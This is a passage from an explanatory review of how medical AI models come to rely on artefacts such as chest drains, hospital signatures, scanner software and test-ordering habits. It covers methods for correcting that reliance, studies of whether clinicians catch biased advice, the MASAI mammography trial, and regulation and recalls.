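Removing only sex or only age left the network no better than chance on the reversed test, presumably because it could still use the other. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a worse outcome, the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. Fay and colleagues' figures show that a second cue can be enough to mislead a network, but not whether the network relied on it more after the first was removed.

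Rebalancing again did nearly as well as the more complex method. Fay and colleagues object that it needs more computation, since it more than tripled the number of training samples in an experiment with brain scans. But their own method was sensitive to its settings. In that experiment, which involved telling younger people from older ones, the full method reached 82.8% accuracy with the links reversed. Without a component that balances the difficulty of the different predictions, it reached only 33.2%, although its accuracy was 94.2% on data that resembled the training set. The version without this component would therefore have scored better on an ordinary held-out test, even though it had failed to remove the shortcuts.

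### Rescaling the scores of a finished model

Retraining is not always possible, especially when a hospital has bought the model from a company. Kina and Petersen instead correct the scores. Because training fits the scores of patients with and without a drain to different disease rates, the correction brings both groups to the same rate:

corrected score = (π\*/π) r / [(π\*/π) r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)]

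Here r is the original score, π is the disease rate in training among patients with the same drain status, and π\* is a reference rate shared by all patients. The formula multiplies the odds by a constant that differs between patients with and without a drain.

In the table of 1,000 X-rays, π is 80% with a drain and 5% without. If π\* is 20%, the formula divides the odds by 16 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 4.75 for patients without.

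| Patient | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Drain in place, lung fully expanded again | 60% | 9% |
| No drain, visible edge of a collapsed lung | 30% | 67% |

The original model ranked the treated patient above the one who urgently needs a drain, and the correction reverses the order. But the correction can't fix a model that has learned nothing about the lungs. After correction, the pure drain detector from earlier, which gives 80% or 5%, would give every patient 20%.

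Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group instead of applying the formula directly. The resulting AUC was 0.73 both when the drain helped and when it misled, as reported earlier. They compared this with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. That method's AUC was 0.81 when the drain helped but 0.45 when it misled.

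The correction may have gone too far in two foundation models. For one of them, MedSigLIP, the AUC was 0.89 when the drain pointed to the right diagnosis and 0.57 when it pointed to the wrong one. After the correction, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.87, so the model did better when the drain was misleading. The test set had only 100 films, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

The method also requires the hospital to know whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen mostly used a second network to detect drains and discarded the films on which it was unsure, but a hospital can't discard patients whose drain status is unclear. In the emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, the correction would raise every score without changing the order of the patients, so the AUC would stay the same. More patients with a collapsed lung would cross the threshold for an alert,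 but there would also be more false alarms.

### Finding the artefact with a language model

Almost all these methods need someone to identify the artefact first. This is hard to avoid because, when two cues predict the label equally well, as in the example of stars and moons, identifying the shortcut requires outside knowledge. An audit such as G-AUDIT can rank possible artefacts, but only among the attributes that someone has recorded.

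Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to supply that knowledge. They took 1,152 chest X-rays, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They used an existing network to convert each X-ray into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers.

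To find the shortcut, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such numbers down into thousands of features, few of which are active on any one image. They kept the 120 features that best separated films with a pneumothorax from films without one. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature highlighted and, without access to drain labels, scored from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue. In one version it looked specifically for tubes, and in the other for anything that wasn't evidence of a pneumothorax. The second version flagged drains as well as heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

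The researchers then trained the classifier with a penalty on how strongly its output depended on the flagged features. The features stayed in the representation, so the method targets only the classifier's reliance on them.

Each classifier's score was its accuracy in the worst of four groups (with and without a pneumothorax, with and without a drain). Standard training scored 33.3%, and training on balanced data scored 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty that used the flagged features matched or exceeded the balanced result. Looking specifically for tubes worked about as well as looking for any spurious cue.

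This is the most promising answer so far to the problem of unnamed artefacts, but it still used some drain labels. The researchers derived the direction of the penalty from films balanced by drain status, and chose the settings by checking accuracy on validation films with known drain status. A hospital facing an unknown artefact could do neither. The results are also modest. Each test group had 25 patients, and even the balanced classifier got 11 of them wrong in its worst group, an accuracy of 56%. Still, a radiologist could review a few dozen short feature descriptions far more quickly than thousands of films.

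### Removing the hospital from tissue slides

In pathology, the suspected confounder is usually known because each slide is labelled with its hospital. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) applied adversarial removal to patches of 80 breast cancer slides from four hospitals. Zhang kept the foundation model fixed and trained only a small projection that adjusted its output. With the foundation model UNI, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUC for distinguishing two types of breast cancer fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Removal was less complete for some other models, such as Phikon-v2, for which the hospital AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

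A low hospital AUC may mean only that one classifier can no longer identify the hospital. Fel and colleagues trained a model on bird photographs to stop using the background, but a more flexible classifier could still recover the background with an AUC of 0.84. Zhang doesn't report training a fresh classifier on the adjusted output. Zhang also tested the projection on the same four hospitals, so the study doesn't show that removing the hospital's signature helps at a new hospital.

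*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) includes such a test on tissue patches. The researchers rescaled each hospital's features to a common average and spread, after which a simple classifier could no longer identify the hospital. They then measured how well models detected tumours at a hospital left out of training.

| Foundation model | AUC at the left-out hospital, original features | AUC after rescaling |
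|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.877 | 0.872 |
| Phikon | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.957 | 0.925 |

Rescaling features to remove differences between hospitals didn't help any of the three models and made two of them worse. One possible reason is that hospitals differ in their patients as well as their scanners. If one hospital's slides contain more tumour, the average features of its slides differ partly because of the tumour, and rescaling removes that difference too. In a study of stomach tissue, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), subtracting each hospital's average cut the accuracy of identifying the hospital from 91% to 71%. A stronger method cut it to below 60%, but without additional benefit to diagnosis.

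Phuntsho and colleagues call the danger over-alignment. They also describe a case in which alignment helped. Vardi and colleagues made the features from different hospitals more similar while adapting UNI to lung cancer, and balanced accuracy at hospitals not used in training rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. Alignment can therefore help or harm, and only a test at new hospitals can show which it does in a particular case.

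To reduce reliance on artefacts, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* compared matched images of the same tissue. When only the stain or scanner differs, a model can learn to ignore that difference without losing information about the disease.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by Alexandre Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv, reports some of the best results from changing the foundation model itself. Fine-tuning ten models raised their average robustness index on the PathoROB benchmark from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for lymph node tissue from five Dutch centres clustered by centre. Afterwards, they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer, even though the fine-tuning used no data from these centres.

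The team found no loss of overall performance on three sets of other tasks. The team's headline figure, a 43% improvement, is based on the models' rankings, and the underlying gains were smaller. On Patho-Bench, a collection of tasks such as tumour grading and survival prediction, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The method worked better for some models than others, and the original Phikon's robustness index rose only from 0.48 to 0.63.

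A model can lose its robustness when developers compress it. Large pathology models are slow, so developers often train a small network to imitate a large one, a process called distillation. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) found that the small networks ranked cells much as the large ones did but lacked their robustness to a new scanner. A hospital should therefore test the version it will run.

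### Dropping or keeping missingness in health records

A developer can remove a cue from a health record by deleting a column. For informative missingness, this means dropping the missing indicators and making sure that filler values and test counts don't still reveal which values are missing.

In Groenwold's simulation, the indicator helped while testing habits stayed the same but did harm when testing became random. A model is therefore safer without the indicators if it is meant for many hospitals or for alerting doctors before they suspect anything. A model used in a single hospital to plan staffing or beds can reasonably keep the indicators, provided someone monitors them.

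Hospitals can monitor how often a test is ordered and compare outcomes for tested and untested patients. In the earlier lactate example, doctors at Hospital A began testing more widely. The share of patients tested rose from 18% to 47.5%, and the sepsis rate among tested patients fell from 50% to 20%. The testing rate is available the same day, so the hospital could notice the change before it knew who had sepsis. Outcomes would then show that the problem was confined to tested patients, since the sepsis rate among untested patients barely changed (1.2% before and 1.0% after).

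The hospital could then correct the scores of tested patients with Kina and Petersen's formula, using 50% as the old rate and 20% as the new one. A score of 70% would become 37%. The correction assumes that tested patients with sepsis look much as they did before, and that tested patients without it do too. The newly tested patients may be less ill, so the hospital would have to check the corrected scores against new outcomes. A hospital that can't do this regularly is better off without the indicators, because the model's output wouldn't show that testing habits had changed.

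## Do clinicians, trials and regulators catch reliance on artefacts?

Most methods of removing an artefact work only if someone has identified it, so some models that reach hospitals will still rely on artefacts. A clinician reading the output might notice that something is wrong. A trial might show that patients don't benefit, or a regulator might keep the model off the market.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

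In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether clinicians notice when a model relies on an irrelevant cue. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read nine descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time.

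For some patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's score for each disease, from 0 to 100. Three of these predictions were deliberately biased. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes one that favoured pneumonia in patients over 80 and another that favoured heart failure in patients with obesity. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray whenever a score reached 50. The researchers had trained the model behind the pneumonia prediction to recognise age, and its heatmap highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age.

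| Advice from | Change in accuracy, scores only | Change in accuracy, scores and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11.3 points lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The participants could have seen that the highlighted bones were irrelevant, since pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. But nearly 67% of them didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may have had no reason to look for such a fault.

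The experiment gave clinicians little chance to learn from experience, because three biased predictions were too few for anyone to notice that one model kept diagnosing pneumonia in old people. In a hospital, a doctor might see hundreds of a model's predictions and later find out which were right.

### Physicians who follow a wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians that kind of feedback. They recruited 241 people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether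 the patient had recovered.

The labels were meaningless because recovery rates were the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The treatment worked in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
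| Share treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated more of the patients with the favourable label and thought the treatment worked better for them. In the second, they also didn't notice that the treatment had no effect. They had enough evidence to find out, since on average they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway.

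Treating patients according to a wrong label can also hide evidence that the label is wrong. In the first experiment, physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. The records of pneumonia patients with asthma had a similar gap.

These results don't show that physicians ignore evidence in general. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and Vinas and colleagues accept that following the system could therefore have been reasonable. With only sixty patients, one physician in the first experiment could also easily have seen recovery rates among treated patients differ by 14 percentage points between the groups, even with meaningless labels. But such chance differences would favour each label equally often, so they can't explain why the average ratings differed by almost 20 points.

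### What helps clinicians resist wrong advice

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested a remedy, which Vinas and colleagues didn't, but on a task much simpler than diagnosis. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI system that was wrong about one kind of sample. Participants told that the system was 20% wrong made errors on 13% of these samples. The error rate was 20% among those told the equivalent, that the system was 80% correct, and 29% among those told nothing. The warning didn't reduce accuracy when the system was right.

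Experience also seems to help. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than medical students did, apparently because they could check an explanation against what they already knew. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, discuss a study of skin cancer diagnosis with more mixed results. Less experienced clinicians often accepted the AI's answer even when they had been confident in their own. Experienced clinicians mostly changed their minds only when unsure, but on the rare occasions when they gave up a confident diagnosis, the AI tended to mislead them.

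There is less support for showing clinicians explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

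Even a careful clinician can notice only a model's wrong answers, and a model that relies on an artefact may give few of them. The drain detector would look accurate to a radiologist who used it only on treated patients.

### The argument that proven benefit is enough

If clinicians can't reliably judge a model's reasons, one response is to measure its results instead, as the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

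London concludes that where medicine's causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. Insisting on a model that people can understand may mean accepting a less accurate one, and some patients will then be misdiagnosed. London also defends the model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, because the prediction was correct given the care they usually received.

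Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View and defends the opposing Explanation View. Holm's main argument concerns patients' choices. Suppose an AI system recommends that a woman have a double mastectomy. Knowing that the system is accurate doesn't tell her why this option is better than the alternatives, so she can't weigh the recommendation against what matters to her.

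This is a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations would expose an artefact, and Jabbour's results suggest that heatmaps often won't. Holm acknowledges the related weakness that clinicians tend to assume the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves in the highlighted area.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that a model helps patients only through how doctors and patients understand and use its output, so the more accurate model doesn't always produce the better outcome. A trial of patient outcomes can test this, because it measures the combined effect of the model and the people using it.

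### The MASAI trial

The strongest case for judging AI by its results comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious findings.

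The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last one). This is a demanding test because it counts cancers that screening didn't catch.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
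| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The trial didn't establish a reduction, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. It was designed to show that AI was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more, and it did. An earlier analysis had found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

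The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI probably found some of the remaining extra cancers earlier than the next screening round would have, while others may never have caused harm. Results from later rounds should help to separate the two.

MASAI is still much stronger evidence than an AUC on archived images. If the system had relied so heavily on artefacts that it sent many cancers to a single reader who then missed them, interval cancers should have risen. Results from outside trials are consistent with this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.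 The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial that the AI caused the difference.

Screening is also a favourable setting for AI because the women come by invitation, mostly without symptoms, so their mammograms contain few traces of a doctor's suspicion or of treatment. A good result in screening is weak evidence of how well a model for emergency patients would work, since their images and records contain many such traces.

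### When a trial result stops applying

The main reply to London is that a trial's result carries over to a new setting only if the cues the model uses still indicate the same thing. A sepsis alert that responds only to lactate orders could do well in a trial at Hospital A if the alerts sped up treatment. If the hospital then started testing everyone's lactate on arrival, as Hospital B does, the alert would flag every patient and the trial's result would no longer apply.

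Drugs are less exposed to this problem, though they too can work differently in patients unlike those in the trial. Aspirin's effect depends on the patient's body, which doesn't change when a hospital buys a new scanner or changes its rules for ordering tests. But an AI model's performance depends on equipment and habits that hospitals change all the time, often without considering the model.

When researchers tested a commercial AI system called Mia on the records of a Scottish breast screening service, its monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% at one threshold. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the rate rose to between 24% and 39%. Nobody had changed the AI system, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed about the same.

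This is close to proof, by the definitions used so far, that the system relies on an acquisition artefact, because its output changed when the machine's software did. The women screened before and after the upgrade were different people, though the steady human recall rate suggests that they were similar. The change doesn't prove that the system learned a shortcut, because there is no evidence that the software version predicted cancer in the training data.

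Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar problem with Google's system. In British mammograms from 2015 and 2016, it would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older type from the same manufacturer. In 2023 the team ran the system at 12 London sites across two screening services, without letting it affect care. At first it flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

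The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the system still ranked the women well and only the threshold was wrong. That is easy to correct if someone monitors the recall rate, which is available within days. A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous. If a new scanner lowered every score in a service organised like MASAI, more cancers would go to a single reader, and the resulting interval cancers could take two years to appear.

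The AI system also changes. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the system used in the MASAI trial as Transpara 1.7.0. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of a mammography model, apparently the same product, with version 2.1. Version 1.7 gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. A hospital that installs the update is using a system that the trial didn't test, although the newer version looks like an improvement.

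The clinicians in a trial can also differ from those who later use the system. Genin and Grote point out that early trials of medical AI often involved only four to eight clinicians, so the results may have depended on which clinicians took part. The radiologists in MASAI were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system.

### Where the two sides agree

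The two positions overlap. London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which someone has shown that it works, developers to find the conditions in which it fails, and hospitals to keep checking its accuracy. He doesn't argue that a successful trial justifies using a model everywhere. Holm accepts that validation is necessary and sometimes sufficient, but not that it is enough when doctor and patient must decide together. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, also calls for continuous monitoring.

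They still disagree about whether a doctor needs an explanation for each patient. Such explanations may be the wrong way to detect reliance on artefacts. A hospital that knows its sepsis alert relies on lactate orders can tell which change of practice would invalidate the trial. But developers and independent testers can establish this reliance before the model goes into use, by deleting the orders and running the model again, so a doctor doesn't need to work it out from a heatmap.

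### What regulators and reporting standards require

In the United States, the FDA authorises AI products as medical devices, usually after the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI devices. In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs approval from an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. These duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices in December 2026.

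Researchers follow separate standards. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist of what to report in a paper about a prediction model. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging how far to trust such a paper.

The AI Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and to use data that suit the place where the system will operate. The FDA's draft guidance also recommends that companies address bias throughout development. Both provisions are broad enough to cover chest drains and hospital markers, but neither specifies a test of whether a model relies on them, such as erasing the drain from an X-ray and running the model again.

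TRIPOD+AI is more specific in one respect, recommending that authors report how and when they measured each predictor and what treatments patients received. These details would help a reader notice that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders. PROBAST+AI includes a question about whether every predictor is available when doctors would use the model. This question works well for health records, where an antibiotic order is a separate item, but less well for images. A model that uses chest X-rays passes because the X-ray is available when the radiologist needs a diagnosis, even if doctors inserted the drains visible in the training images only after making that diagnosis.

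TRIPOD+AI covers both how the researchers handled missing data and what users should do when an input is unavailable. The AI Act requires data to be as complete and free of errors as possible. That doesn't address informative missingness, because a record with no lactate result can be accurate if nobody ordered the test.

The FDA's draft and TRIPOD+AI both call for results in relevant subgroups, and TRIPOD+AI also covers differences between hospitals. Researchers usually report results by age, sex and ethnicity. A study could follow TRIPOD+AI fully without reporting separate results for patients with and without a drain, because its authors decide which subgroups are relevant.

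Monitoring after release is the least settled of these requirements. European law requires manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform in use, and the AI Act also requires a monitoring plan for high-risk systems. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can also authorise planned changes to a model in advance, along with the company's plan for testing them, so that each update doesn't need a new authorisation. In September 2025, the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice.

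US law also relies on clinicians' judgement. It exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the models in Jabbour's experiment, but that experiment still gives reason to doubt that being able to review the basis for a model's recommendations is enough to protect patients.

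### Published evidence and recalls

Many authorised devices have little public evidence to support them. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen companies' unpublished data, but a hospital choosing a product can't examine them.

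Subgroup results are also scarce. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505. Of those studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age. Every hospital records sex and age, so separate results for patients with and without a chest drain are probably much rarer.

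Recalls are a poor substitute for this evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, about 6%. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement.

Reliance on artefacts could be common even though few devices are recalled, because a company usually recalls a device after someone has noticed a fault and traced it to the product. If the drain detector misses a collapsed lung in the emergency department, the staff see one error of a kind that radiologists also make. The pattern would appear only if someone collected the missed cases and checked which patients had a drain.
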